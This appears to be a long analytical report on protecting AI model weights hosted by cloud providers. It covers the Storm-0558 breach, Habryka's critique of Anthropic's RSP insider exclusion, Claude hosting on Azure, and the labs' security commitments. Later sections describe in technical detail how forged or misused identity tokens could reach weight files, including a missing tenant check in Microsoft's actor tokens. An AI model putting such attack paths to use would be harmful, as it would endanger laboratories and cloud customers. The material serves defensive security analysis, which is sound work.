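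A House bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, comes closer to the old Board's role. It would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA to review major incidents of any kind, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. The bill includes rules on conflicts of interest and access to information, two of the areas where the Microsoft review is hardest for outsiders to assess. The new board would need a majority vote to open an investigation, and ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* notes that it could neither regulate companies nor enforce rules. Both proposals still have to pass Congress.

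It is unclear whether CISA ever carried out the annual check of providers proposed in Recommendation 7. Unless it publishes one, a laboratory comparing Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle on these practices has to rely largely on what each company says about itself, as the Board did in 2024.

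## The view that weights are only as safe as the provider that hosts them

The Board's findings give laboratories a reason to prefer providers with better controls, but a laboratory that chooses carefully still puts its weights on another company's machines. On a more pessimistic view, the laboratory's own precautions can't make up for this, because an attacker can steal the weights from the provider without breaching the laboratory, or the provider can steal them itself.

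Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, made the fullest public case for this view in November 2025. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025), he argued that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had promised to protect its weights from thieves it could not stop.

He started from a general claim: a laboratory's weights are at most as secure as the companies that supply its computing. Let $s_0$ stand for how hard it is to steal the weights from the laboratory's own systems, and $s_1$ to $s_n$ for how hard it is to steal them from each of $n$ providers, counting any protections the laboratory has added there. A thief who can choose will pick the easiest target, so the overall difficulty is

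$$s = \min(s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n).$$

Adding a provider can lower $s$ but can't raise it. It also creates another copy of the weights that could be stolen. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three providers has an independent 1 percent chance per year of having the weights stolen. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then $1 - 0.99^3$, or about 3 percent.

The provider's security limits how safe the weights are only if someone who controls its machines can read the weights on them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent that by keeping data encrypted in memory.

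Habryka's charge against Anthropic was narrower. He cared whether the company's published commitments meant anything. He did not think its choice of hosting was especially reckless, and he was unsure whether good security at Anthropic would be good for the world. Saying that such a theft is unlikely therefore only partly answers him, because a company that promises protection against a group breaks the promise if that group could succeed, even if it never tries.

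### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards the company must have in place before it trains or releases more dangerous models. Under the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard in version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, Anthropic committed to being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights."

The attackers in its scope included criminal and terrorist groups, politically motivated hackers, corporate espionage teams and Anthropic's own employees. It excluded state programs that target Anthropic specifically. It also excluded about ten other groups that have a state's resources or backing and can build new attacks from zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

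Habryka's first premise was that an espionage team at Amazon, Google or Microsoft is a corporate espionage team like any other. He thought it very unlikely that these companies were among the ten or so excluded groups. The theft he had in mind would have no state backing and would need no zero-days. He also thought that if Amazon and Google were excluded, so many other organizations would be too that the number could not stay near ten.

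This premise is weaker than he suggested. Anthropic defined the excluded groups by their capabilities, so it doesn't matter whether a particular theft would need a zero-day. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have larger budgets than many governments and employ people to look for zero-days. One could fairly place all three among the excluded groups and still leave most corporate spies in scope. But Anthropic's staff relied on a different exclusion when they replied to him.

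### From a data center to a copy of the weights

Habryka's second premise was that copies of Claude's weights sat in many of Amazon's and Google's data centers. He inferred this because customers could use Claude in many of those companies' cloud regions. He included Microsoft's data centers too, because Microsoft had just announced that it would offer Claude on Foundry, its platform for AI models. He assumed that these were ordinary facilities, and he doubted that Anthropic had its own cameras there or access logs that the provider could not alter.

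He then argued that a senior executive at a provider could order an espionage team to take the weights. The team would need to succeed in only one data center. It might change a few entries in the access logs, or redirect the traffic that sets up a new Claude server so that the weights go to a machine it controls.

His last premise was that physical access defeats ordinary protections. A server that answers users' requests has to hold the weights in memory in a usable form, so encrypting the disks doesn't protect them while the model is running. Habryka thought that a competent team with unlimited access to such a machine could extract the weights without much difficulty. He cited a paper in which Anthropic described measures that would make this nearly impossible, and noted that most of them were not standard in data centers.

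He also took the paper's framing and timing as a sign that Anthropic's own providers fell short. Both are weak evidence, because a company can publish advice for a whole industry without revealing what its contracts already require.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied under Habryka's post that the company extends its ASL-3 protections to every cloud environment and had made no exceptions for the ones Habryka named. He would not discuss specific partners. Anthropic had outlined the requirement six months earlier, in its May 2025 report on implementing the standard. Partners had to have equivalent controls, including code review by more than one person, audit logs, penetration tests, protections against insiders and an approval step for access to deployed models.

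Controls like these work well against an employee acting alone but would do much less against an executive who can tell the approvers to approve. In his first reply, Clinton made clear that the same standard applied in every cloud, but not whether it would stop such an executive. When Habryka asked him directly, Clinton answered, by Habryka's account, that Anthropic's May 2025 revision, which excluded "sophisticated insiders," addressed the concern.

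Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, said the scenario was outside the policy's scope and doubted it was realistic. He didn't think the providers had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that executives were likely to approve such a theft unless AI became far more capable.

Habryka did not think it likely either. He estimated about a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three companies had an espionage team capable of the theft, and about a 6 percent chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. He thought the scandal would be about as large as the one over Volkswagen's emissions cheating, which was very large but also showed that big companies sometimes commit fraud.

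On these figures, the chance that a provider would order a theft and succeed is at most about 6 percent for that year, or about 3 percent if willingness and ability are unrelated and a capable team always succeeds. Both inputs are one person's guesses, and he gave no data to support them.

### Who counts as an insider

Anthropic's replies came to depend on a footnote. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised strong controls against "basic" insiders but placed "sophisticated" insiders out of scope. These terms refer to a person's access, regardless of skill. A basic insider has no access to the systems that process the weights, while a sophisticated insider has persistent access or "can request time-limited access to systems that process model weights."

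The technicians and managers of a data center that runs Claude have physical access to such systems. So if they count as insiders at all, they are sophisticated insiders, and the promise does not cover them. Anthropic adopted this exclusion in May 2025, only six months before Habryka wrote, and described the change as a minor revision. Before then, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

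Habryka took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic, or at most its contractors. Karnofsky thought it natural to include people at partner companies who have authorized access, and pointed to CISA's definition of insider threats. Another participant in the discussion searched *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND that Anthropic cites in its policy. The report gives company employees as an example of insiders, so the term could include others, but nearly every passage on the subject mentions only employees.

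The wording of the policy favors Habryka. Anthropic attached the footnote to the words "internal employees" and justified the new exclusion by citing the small number of "employees" who might be able to steal a model. A separate clause requires Anthropic to document how models hosted in partners' data centers meet the same criteria. That clause would mean much less if the policy excluded the people who run those data centers as insiders.

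Habryka was 75 percent confident that a neutral third party would agree with his reading. He also reported that the answers he got from 5 to 15 people and several language models supported it. Those answers are weak evidence, because he chose whom to ask and how to phrase the question.

The two readings exclude very different numbers of people from the promise. Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, when he had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that he had meant people with authorized access to the weights themselves, and he doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had it. He had asked around but was still not sure why the footnote referred to "systems" instead.

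This answer changed the dispute, because if Anthropic's policy excluded only people with authorized access to the weights, then Anthropic had promised to stop a data center manager who lacked that access. Karnofsky accepted this, saying he thought of partner employees with physical access but no authorization as within the policy's scope. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, but he added that the judgment was not his to make and that he didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls.

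Habryka still thought it unlikely that Anthropic had this protection. By then, the two men mainly disagreed about how hard it is for someone with physical access to a running server to extract the weights. Neither cited a test of the machines that run Claude.

Habryka suggested three ways to fix the policy, in order of preference: openly exempting the large providers, replacing the word "insider," or defining it clearly. Karnofsky said he would push for the next version to clarify or revise the point. Anthropic has since replaced version 2.2.

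### Whose machines run Claude

In a postscript, Habryka made a more serious charge with much less confidence. He guessed that, with Claude coming to Microsoft's data centers, many attackers without a state's capabilities could now reach the weights. His reason was that, as he understood it, Microsoft's data center security was generally known to be substantially worse than Google's or Amazon's, but he gave no source for the comparison. He wrote that he had prepared the post for publication after Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, expressed concern about the Microsoft deal.

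The postscript depends on the weights being on Microsoft's machines. The launch on Foundry probably did not put them there in November 2025.

The announcements from that month are unclear on this point. Anthropic (2025) said it would buy $30 billion of computing capacity on Azure and that Foundry customers would be able to use Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 4.5. Microsoft did not say in its launch post where these models would run. A reader could easily have assumed they would run on Azure.

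Later pages suggest otherwise. A June 2026 edition of Anthropic's developer guide, *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, said that Claude ran on Anthropic's infrastructure during the preview and that the arrangement with Azure covered billing and access. A Microsoft moderator gave a similar answer on the company's help forum in April 2026, saying that even if a customer selected a region in Sweden or Germany, requests were not processed entirely inside Azure's data centers (Microsoft Q&A, 2026).

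None of this evidence dates from November 2025. But Anthropic was still calling the product a preview in June 2026, and nothing suggests that it had run the models on Azure and then moved them off.

The Foundry case also exposes a weakness in Habryka's second premise. A cloud region on a product page shows where a customer can order a model, but the weights may be elsewhere. The evidence for Amazon and Google is better. Anthropic called Amazon its primary cloud provider and training partner in the same announcement. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, Microsoft Azure, Nvidia ink $30 billion compute pact* also lists a cluster of Amazon's own AI chips for Anthropic and an agreement for Anthropic to use Google's chips.

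The postscript's premise came true about seven months later, when Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* announced that customers could run Claude on Azure, starting with Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5. It described the other option, "hosted on Anthropic," as the former preview. Virtualization Review's *As Fable, Mythos Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026) covered the launch on June 30.

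Microsoft says that Anthropic operates the inference, meaning that Anthropic runs the model on users' requests. Microsoft supplies the infrastructure. This arrangement may reduce the number of Microsoft employees who need to log in to the servers, but it doesn't change who controls the buildings, which is all that Habryka's argument about physical access depends on.

The current edition of Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* gives customers these choices:

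| Claude models in Foundry | Can run on Azure | Can run on "Anthropic infrastructure" |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, 5 and 5.5; Sonnet 5 and 5.5; Haiku 4.5 and 5.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 4.5 to 4.7; Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 | No | Yes |
| Fable and Mythos, versions 5 to 5.2 | No | Yes |

When a model has both options, Azure is the default. At the launch, Anthropic said it aimed to offer the same models and features in both places over time, so the last row should not be read as a judgment on Microsoft's security.

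"Anthropic infrastructure" is also ambiguous, because Anthropic doesn't say in its guide whose data centers the phrase refers to. Constellation Research reports that Anthropic has agreements with all three large providers and plans for its own data centers, including a $50 billion project with Fluidstack. The phrase could include the Azure capacity that Anthropic agreed to buy in 2025, in which case even the weights of Fable and Mythos might be in a Microsoft data center. For the same reason, nobody outside the companies can rule out that some Claude weights were on Azure when Habryka wrote.

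Foundry also offers OpenAI's GPT models, and Microsoft advertised access to both families on one platform when it added Claude. The Claude preview showed that a listing on Foundry doesn't establish whose machines hold a model's weights, so a customer needs an explicit statement about hosting for each model.

### Break-ins and theft by the provider

Habryka's post combines two threats. His main argument is about theft by the provider, in which the company or its executives take a customer's weights for themselves. The postscript is about break-ins, in which an outsider defeats the provider's security and takes the weights.

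The Storm-0558 intrusion is direct evidence only about break-ins. The group got in against Microsoft's wishes, Microsoft worked to remove it, and the company found no sign of a malicious insider. Nothing in the Board's report suggests that Microsoft, Amazon or Google would steal from a customer. Microsoft managed its keys poorly, but how well a provider manages its keys doesn't show whether it is honest.

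The report therefore has no bearing on most of Habryka's premises, including what Anthropic promised, where Claude's weights are, and whether an executive would order a theft. It also doesn't address the premise about physical access, because the Board described an attack carried out over the internet with forged tokens.

It does support his general claim that a provider's failure can undo a customer's precautions. The State Department noticed the intrusion through its logs, but only Microsoft could fix the flaw that let the group in.

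The Board's report partly supports the postscript. Its criticism of Microsoft fits Habryka's low opinion of the company. But the Board compared how providers handle keys and tokens, while Habryka was writing about data center security. He also feared attackers less capable than a state, and the success of a group as skilled as Storm-0558 doesn't show that a criminal gang could have done the same.

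For a similar reason, a successful attack on Claude by a group like Storm-0558 might not have broken Anthropic's promise. In its May 2025 report, Anthropic excluded nation-state attackers and other groups of comparable skill from the standard. It did consider attacks on cloud providers as a route to the weights, so the promise would have covered a criminal gang that reached them that way.

Insider and outsider threats overlap when an outsider takes over an insider's account, as Storm-0558 did with the Affirmed engineer's in 2021. If a criminal group did the same at one of Anthropic's providers, Anthropic's promise would still cover the attack, even if it excluded the employee whose account was used. Anthropic would therefore need to limit what a provider's employees can do with their access, however much it trusts them.

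The Board's report also indirectly supports Habryka's doubt that Anthropic could check what a provider told it. He thought Anthropic could do little to confirm where its servers were, what the cameras covered or whether the access logs were accurate. Microsoft's customers could not discover for themselves that its crash-dump account of the key theft was wrong. Microsoft was not covering up a theft of its own, but if it had been, customers would have had to rely on the same logs and explanations.

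## The view that relying on a large provider is reasonable

Habryka argued that a provider could defeat a laboratory's precautions. One can accept this and still think it reasonable to keep weights with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Perhaps the most dangerous thieves can't exploit the weakness, the provider has too much to lose by stealing the weights, or the laboratory has nowhere safer to keep them.

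### Which thieves matter most

In his exchange with Habryka, Karnofsky wrote that for models as capable as those of late 2025, he worried mainly about individual terrorists and small groups. He thought that security that "screens off most opportunistic attackers" would contain that danger, and that theft by a provider would not add much to it, though he said it could once models became more capable.

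His reasoning depends on what each thief would do with the weights. A terrorist group might use a model to help build a weapon, but it would first have to break into a large provider. An executive at a rival company would want a commercial advantage and have every reason to keep the copy secret. Theft by a provider would hurt the laboratory badly but put few other people in danger.

On this threat model, the Storm-0558 intrusion also matters less, because a terrorist cell probably could not have carried it out.

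The best objection predates Karnofsky's comment. Greenblatt (2025), in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, criticized Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to stop promising protection against "sophisticated" insiders. Anthropic's stated reasons were that stolen weights contributed little to the risk of amateurs making weapons, and that the risks from a model that could do an entry-level researcher's job did not depend on theft.

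Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed both. He argued that someone might steal a valuable model for commercial reasons and that copies could then spread widely. If so, the person who misuses the model need not be the thief, and Karnofsky's reasoning is somewhat weaker.

Greenblatt's second point was that a model that can replace an entry-level researcher could speed up the development of other models, he guessed by a factor of about 1.5. A less careful developer with a stolen copy would get the same help. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard also had to last until models reached the next threshold, which Greenblatt thought might not happen until AI was making research about five times faster. The standard may therefore be adequate for the first model it covers but far too weak for later ones.

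He had some sympathy for Anthropic's position on weapons, and he did not consider slightly weaker security a big deal for Claude Opus 4, the model Anthropic was then releasing. He and Karnofsky disagreed more about how long security designed for the models of 2025 would be enough than about those models themselves.

Events since then favor Greenblatt. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, cites a British government assessment that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks now double at least every four months, down from every eight. Its author thinks that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 may rival some of the most sophisticated hacking groups. If that is right, a small group with a stolen copy that has no safeguards could attack targets that previously only a state could. Karnofsky limited his argument to the models of the time, so a laboratory needs to check whether it still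 holds before applying it to newer ones.

### Whether a provider would risk it

The entrepreneur Max Hodak argued to Habryka on Twitter that Microsoft would be deterred from stealing a competitor's weights because getting caught would hurt it far more than the weights could help. He wrote that the theft would almost certainly be a felony, with prison for executives and probably a criminal case against the company. He also argued that the victim would have powerful tools in court under trade secrets law, and that Microsoft would suffer permanent damage. He put the chance that Microsoft had a team spying on its own American customers at about zero.

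Habryka agreed that the theft looked like a bad bet in November 2025 but thought that could change within months. He imagined figures that make the disagreement easier to see. Let $d$ be the share of a provider's market value that depends on having the best model, and $q$ the amount by which stolen weights would raise its chance of having it. Let $p$ be the chance of getting caught, and $L$ the share of its value that the provider would then lose. Leaving aside law and conscience, the theft pays roughly when

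$$d \cdot q > p \cdot L.$$

In Habryka's example, $d = 0.3$, $q = 0.1$ and $p = 0.1$. The expected gain is then 3 percent of the company's value, and the theft pays if getting caught would cost the company less than 30 percent of its value. If getting caught would halve the company's value, the theft would pay only if the chance of detection were below 6 percent.

The formula treats the company as one decision-maker, which favors Habryka's argument. An executive who orders the theft risks prison but receives only a small part of the gain. But executives don't always weigh such risks well, as Habryka argued by comparing Microsoft with Volkswagen, which he thought had much less to gain.

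The Volkswagen fraud is good evidence against Hodak's "about zero", but it is a poor guide to how often large companies do such things, because we don't know how many faced a similar temptation and resisted it. A cloud provider's business also depends on trust. If Microsoft stole from one customer, every customer that stores secrets with it would have reason to leave, so $L$ might be unusually large.

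The two men disagreed most about detection. A provider that wanted to profit from stolen weights would have to let some of its engineers study or run them, and any of them could disclose the theft. But a laboratory can't count on a whistleblower or, if Habryka is right, on the provider's access logs. A laboratory that gets its own reliable record of who touches its servers raises $p$, which strengthens deterrence even if the laboratory never accuses anyone.

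The threat of American prosecution does little to deter outside intruders who work for another state. Fear of losing customers gives a provider some reason to invest in defenses, but the Board's account shows that this incentive can fail. Customers noticed Microsoft's 2021 outage at once, but they could not see that the company had stopped rotating keys afterwards.

### The laboratories' own record

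A laboratory that left its provider would have to protect its data centers itself or find someone else to do it. The laboratories' record so far doesn't suggest that they would obviously do better. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists four incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic:

| Date | Laboratory | What happened | What outsiders got |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI | A hacker reportedly broke into the internal messaging system | Private information about the company's technology |
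| March 2026 | Anthropic | The company misconfigured its content management system | Information about Mythos Preview before the planned announcement |
| Later in March 2026 | Anthropic | The company exposed source code by mistake | The code of its Claude Code application |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | An unauthorized group reportedly got in through access meant for a contractor | Use of Mythos Preview, on the day its limited release began |

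Two of these were simple mistakes that happened without an attacker. The April incident is more worrying because the group reached a model that Anthropic was withholding from the public. It also resembles the 2021 compromise of the Affirmed engineer's account at Microsoft. In both cases the weak point was someone who had recently joined the organization or was still outside it.

None of the four, as the essay describes them, involved a copy of the weights. Someone with unauthorized access to a model can use it only until the laboratory cuts them off, whereas someone with the weights can run it indefinitely. Laboratories also guard weights more closely than marketing drafts. Anthropic says in its Transparency Hub, updated in July 2026, that it protects its models with two-party controls, checks each user's access and requires multifactor authentication. In October 2024 it described plans to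 give staff only temporary access to weights and to plant fake weights as bait for intruders. These are Anthropic's own descriptions, and the 2024 plans were explicitly non-binding.

The essay also gives an outside estimate of how good the laboratories' security is. It uses RAND's scale of five security levels, of which the top three matter here:

- Security Level 3 (SL3) can probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders.
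- SL4 can probably stop most standard operations by the leading state hacking organizations and others of similar ability.
- SL5 could plausibly stop most of the operations to which the very best of those organizations give top priority.

The essay places the leading laboratories at about SL3, but this is one person's judgment, and it is in tension with the essay's remark that the incidents at Anthropic demonstrate a low baseline. The essay credits Anthropic with some more advanced measures, including letting machines run only approved programs and limiting how quickly data can leave the network. The limit makes a large file, such as a set of weights, slow to steal, but Anthropic enforces it in its network, whereas SL4 calls for enforcement in hardware.

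Anthropic says that independent assessors evaluate its security and that it makes the resulting documents available. Such documents can show that a company follows a standard, but they are weaker evidence than a public review of an actual intrusion, like the Board's review of Microsoft.

A large provider has more resources for security than a laboratory. Microsoft, for example, could keep staff working for months on dozens of theories about the stolen key, which few younger companies could do while running a business. But Microsoft's size also caused some of the problem, because it was running an old consumer login system alongside its enterprise one. A laboratory has fewer products and far less old technology to defend.

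The comparison also has a flaw as a defense of providers. A laboratory that rents computing still needs its own security, because a thief can attack either company. If it moved to its own data center, it would take over only the provider's share of the security work, which includes protecting the buildings, the hardware and the control plane (the management layer through which administrators start machines and grant permissions). The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened in the laboratories' own share of that work and could have happened wherever the weights were stored. They show that laboratories make mistakes, but they are weak evidence about how well a laboratory would run a data center.

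### Few sellers, and what a dedicated site changes

A laboratory that distrusts all the large providers may still have no practical alternative to using one, because training and serving the most capable models takes very large clusters of specialized chips, which few organizations can supply. Even Anthropic, with billions to spend on computing, depends on three of its competitors to provide it.

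Scarcity explains why a laboratory rents computing, but it doesn't make the weights any safer. A laboratory that can't find secure computing could train fewer models or release them later. But Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer stops to improve its protections while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their influence. This argument has some force, but every laboratory can make it, and if they all do, none of them will improve its protections.

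Anthropic has since shown that it can slow down in at least one respect. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei might extend the delay if progress by January did not satisfy him. Johnson describes the aim as stronger safeguards against unauthorized hacking, which need not include better protection for weights, and a laboratory must still store the weights while it delays a release.

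A laboratory can partly address the risk of relying on a provider by using a dedicated data center. Because no other customers use the building, fewer people need access, and the laboratory can ask for its own cameras and logs. Anthropic's planned project with Fluidstack is one example.

How much this helps depends on who runs the site. If a partner employs the technicians and manages the machines, the laboratory has replaced one operator with another, possibly one with less experience of attacks by states. If a large provider runs the site through its usual identity system, a forged token might work there too. A laboratory should therefore ask who holds the administrators' accounts and signing keys, regardless of who owns the site.

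A dedicated site also protects only the weights that stay there. By Habryka's formula, weights are only as secure as the weakest place that holds a copy. A fourth, better-guarded location therefore adds almost no security for a model that customers can run in three providers' clouds.

The benefit is greatest for models that a laboratory never sells. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes "differential security", under which laboratories would give stronger protection to internal models that pose more risk than their best public one. These include versions without safeguards, which staff use for testing, and models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study the results. The paper recommends security of about SL4 or better for these models. They serve far fewer users than a public product, so a laboratory could more easily keep them off shared machines.

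The proposal requires a laboratory to identify and assess each of its internal models, and the essay warns that staff will resist controls that make their work too difficult. The proposal is still more practical than leaving the cloud altogether. A laboratory could rely on a provider for the models it sells there and accept the extra cost of separate hosting for the few whose theft would do the most harm.

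### What Anthropic and OpenAI now promise

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on July 8. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Three of its capability thresholds bear on the theft of weights:

| What the models can do | What Anthropic plans on its own | What it recommends for every developer |
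|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that theft of weights won't make individuals and small teams much more dangerous |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of these types | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses | Security that would probably be close to SL4 |
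| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Ambitious security research, and AI analysis of logs from its own development work | Security that would probably be close to SL4, with even state-backed users in scope |

The first row closely matches the threat model of Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy. In the other two, Anthropic concedes much of Greenblatt's objection by accepting that more capable models need more than ordinary strong security. But it places SL4 only in the last column, and says it cannot commit to those recommendations unilaterally.

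Writing for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund conclude in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic kept its existing protections but weakened its commitments for the future. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from demanding standards and could lower them if competitors did less. Now it starts from a lower level and goes further only if others do or if it has a clear lead. It has also promised a serious effort to match any competitor's more effective protections when the cost is comparable. Williams and Freund preferred an honest statement of limits to promises that Anthropic would not keep.

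The change matters for cloud hosting in particular because Clinton also wrote, in his November 2025 reply to Habryka, that Anthropic would eventually extend its protections for ASL-4 and above to the cloud. Three months later, the security standard that Anthropic had called ASL-4 became a recommendation to the industry.

Anthropic also recommends that developers whose models can automate research defend against the strongest plausible attackers that are not part of a credible, industry-wide safety regime. Companies inside such a regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. Until Amazon, Google and Microsoft join one, a laboratory following this advice has to plan for theft by its providers. If they joined, it could stop planning for that, but it would still have to plan for a break-in at one of them.

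Anthropic's Transparency Hub is more specific about the companies that host its systems. Vendors that store Anthropic's data or host its infrastructure must accept extra security terms in their contracts. They must also have a documented security program, independent audits and recognized certifications. These requirements are sensible, but an auditor normally checks what the standard covers. If the standard neglects signing keys, as the Board found the US government's own rules did, a provider could pass an audit with a weakness like Microsoft's.

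Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Anthropic uses a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet legal requirements such as California's SB 53, and says this framework also covers how it protects model weights. A laboratory's legal commitments on weight security may therefore differ from its better-known voluntary ones.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires additional safety and security controls during development for models that have reached, or that OpenAI expects to reach, "Critical" capability in one of the areas of risk it tracks. These models need the controls "regardless of whether or when they are externally deployed." *Closing the AI Security Gap*, which quotes this provision, describes it as unusual for such a policy to accept that a model can need stronger protection before anyone outside the company uses it.

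The author finds the details of those extra controls vague or missing. The rule could also miss some dangerous models, because OpenAI might never evaluate an internal version it doesn't plan to release. It could also miss a model that poses more risk than the public ones but doesn't clearly reach the Critical level. The quoted provision applies equally to machines OpenAI owns and machines it rents, but it doesn't specify what a provider would have to do to meet it.

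## Whether a breach like this one would reach model weights, and who would notice

The breach that the Board investigated gave intruders access to mailboxes. It matters for model weights if an intruder who compromised a provider's identity system could also reach a model's weight files and copy them before anyone noticed.

### From a login to the weights

An intruder who can forge tokens does not have any weights yet. He can pass as someone else, and what he gains depends on which services accept his tokens. In a typical cloud, the route to a model has three stages:

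1. He gets a token that names one of the laboratory's administrators, or a program that the laboratory allows to read its files.
2. He presents the token to the control plane, the cloud's management layer, where he can list what the laboratory keeps. If he is posing as a powerful enough administrator, he can also grant himself permissions he lacks.
3. He copies the weights from storage, or from a machine that is running the model.

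Encrypting the stored files doesn't necessarily block the last stage, because storage services usually decrypt a file for anyone with permission to read it. A laboratory can encrypt its files with a separate key, but if it keeps that key in the provider's key service, that service uses the same identity system to check who is making a request. An intruder who impersonates an authorized program then gets both the file and the key. Keeping the key elsewhere avoids this for stored files, but doesn't protect weights in the memory of a running machine.

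A stolen signing key opens some services directly and others indirectly. Let $A(k)$ be the set of services that accept tokens signed with key $k$, and let $G(x)$ be the set of services an intruder can enter using what he finds or creates inside service $x$. His reach $R$ is the smallest set for which

$$A(k) \subseteq R \quad \text{and} \quad G(x) \subseteq R \text{ for every } x \in R.$$

The weights are exposed if $R$ includes the laboratory's storage or the machines that run the model. This can happen even if the storage service would reject a token signed with $k$. For example, an engineer's mailbox might contain a password or a link that opens the laboratory's files.

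### How far the stolen key reached

Storm-0558 used the stolen key to read email, and no public evidence shows that the group used it for anything else. Microsoft told the Board that, based on its logs and its direct tracking of the group, it was confident the intrusion affected only Exchange Online. In March 2024 Microsoft added that its continuing investigation had found no further impact on customers.

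According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the group could also have used the key on other applications that relied on Microsoft's identity system, including some that outside companies had built. Some of these accepted the key by design because they served consumer accounts, while others accepted it by mistake, as Exchange Online did.

The most detailed public analysis of what the stolen key could access is Wiz's *Compromised Microsoft Key*, published in July 2023, ten days after Microsoft disclosed the intrusion. Microsoft publishes separate lists of public keys for different kinds of application. Wiz's researchers compared the current lists with older copies in the Internet Archive. One key, listed since at least 2016, had disappeared between June 27 and July 5, 2023, and its fingerprint matched the one Microsoft had given for the stolen key. The key's certificate had expired in April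 2021, more than two years before the intrusion.

From the lists that had included the key, Wiz worked out which applications would have accepted it:

| Who can sign in to the application | Would a token signed with the stolen key have worked? |
|---|---|
| Personal accounts only | Yes |
| Personal accounts and accounts from any organization | Yes for personal accounts, and for organizations' accounts too if the developer had not added a check on the type of key |
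| Accounts from any organization, but no personal accounts | Only if the developer had chosen the wrong list of keys |
| Accounts from one organization | No |

Applications that used version 1.0 of Microsoft's sign-in protocol did not rely on the key. Wiz named SharePoint, Teams and OneDrive among Microsoft's own affected products. The last row of the table is reassuring for laboratories, because an internal tool that admitted only a laboratory's own staff would have rejected the forged tokens.

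Neither Wiz nor the Board reported that the key worked on Azure's storage service or its control plane. Wiz wrote that an identity provider's signing key can open any mailbox, file service or cloud account, but it was describing such keys in general. The published analyses leave open whether $A(k)$ for this key includes Azure storage or management.

A Microsoft spokesperson at first called many of the claims in Wiz's analysis "speculative and not evidence-based," according to The Record's *Microsoft disputes report that Chinese hackers could have accessed suite of programs*. Wiz replied that Microsoft's security response team had reviewed the text. Microsoft then said that Wiz had described hypothetical attacks whose outcomes Microsoft had not observed. In CyberScoop's *Microsoft downplays damaging report on Chinese hacking its own engineers vetted*, Shir Tamari, who wrote the analysis, says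 that Microsoft's engineers corrected his work and eventually approved all of it. Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency hacker, called the analysis unimpeachable.

Wiz described the access the key could give, while Microsoft described the access it had seen the group use. The Board later agreed with Wiz about what the key could give access to, and Wiz noted that Microsoft's September 2023 account had confirmed Wiz's finding about the faulty code libraries.

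The question of who would notice is harder to settle. Tamari noted that some applications keep their own copy of Microsoft's public keys and might have gone on accepting tokens signed with the stolen key after Microsoft revoked it. Few developers record which key signed each token, and Williams doubted that they or Microsoft had the logs to establish what had happened.

Ami Luttwak, Wiz's chief technology officer, asked in CRN's *Wiz CTO* whether any logs proved that the group had not used the key in other ways. He assumed that such an advanced attacker would have used any further access it had. That assumption is weaker than his question, because accessing each additional service would have raised the risk of discovery, and both Microsoft and the Board thought the group had been selective.

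### The actor-token flaw

A closer parallel to the theft of weights is a flaw that the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found in July 2025 in Entra, Microsoft's enterprise identity system. As Mollema explains in *One Token to rule them all* (2025), the flaw would have let him act as the top administrator of almost any organization that used Entra, without having to steal a key.

Microsoft's services sometimes make requests to one another on a user's behalf. To do this, Exchange obtained an actor token signed by Entra and wrapped it in a second, unsigned token that named the user. For the next 24 hours, anyone who held the actor token could wrap it in a new token naming any user, without contacting Entra again, and Microsoft had no way to revoke the actor token.

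An actor token should have worked only inside the tenant it came from, but an old interface to the directory, the Azure AD Graph API, did not enforce this. Let $a$ be the contents of the actor token, $t_a$ the tenant it came from, and $t$ the tenant named in the wrapper. The interface should have applied the rule

$$\text{accept if } \mathrm{Verify}(pk, a, \sigma) \text{ is true and } t_a = t,$$

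but it left out the second condition. Mollema discovered this when he changed the tenant in a wrapper and expected a refusal. He got an error message saying that the user did not exist, so he tried again with a user who did, and the interface returned the data.

As in the 2023 intrusion, Microsoft's software checked a signature but not whether that signature justified the access. But a record of every genuine token, like Google's, would not have been enough to stop this attack, because Microsoft had issued the actor token.

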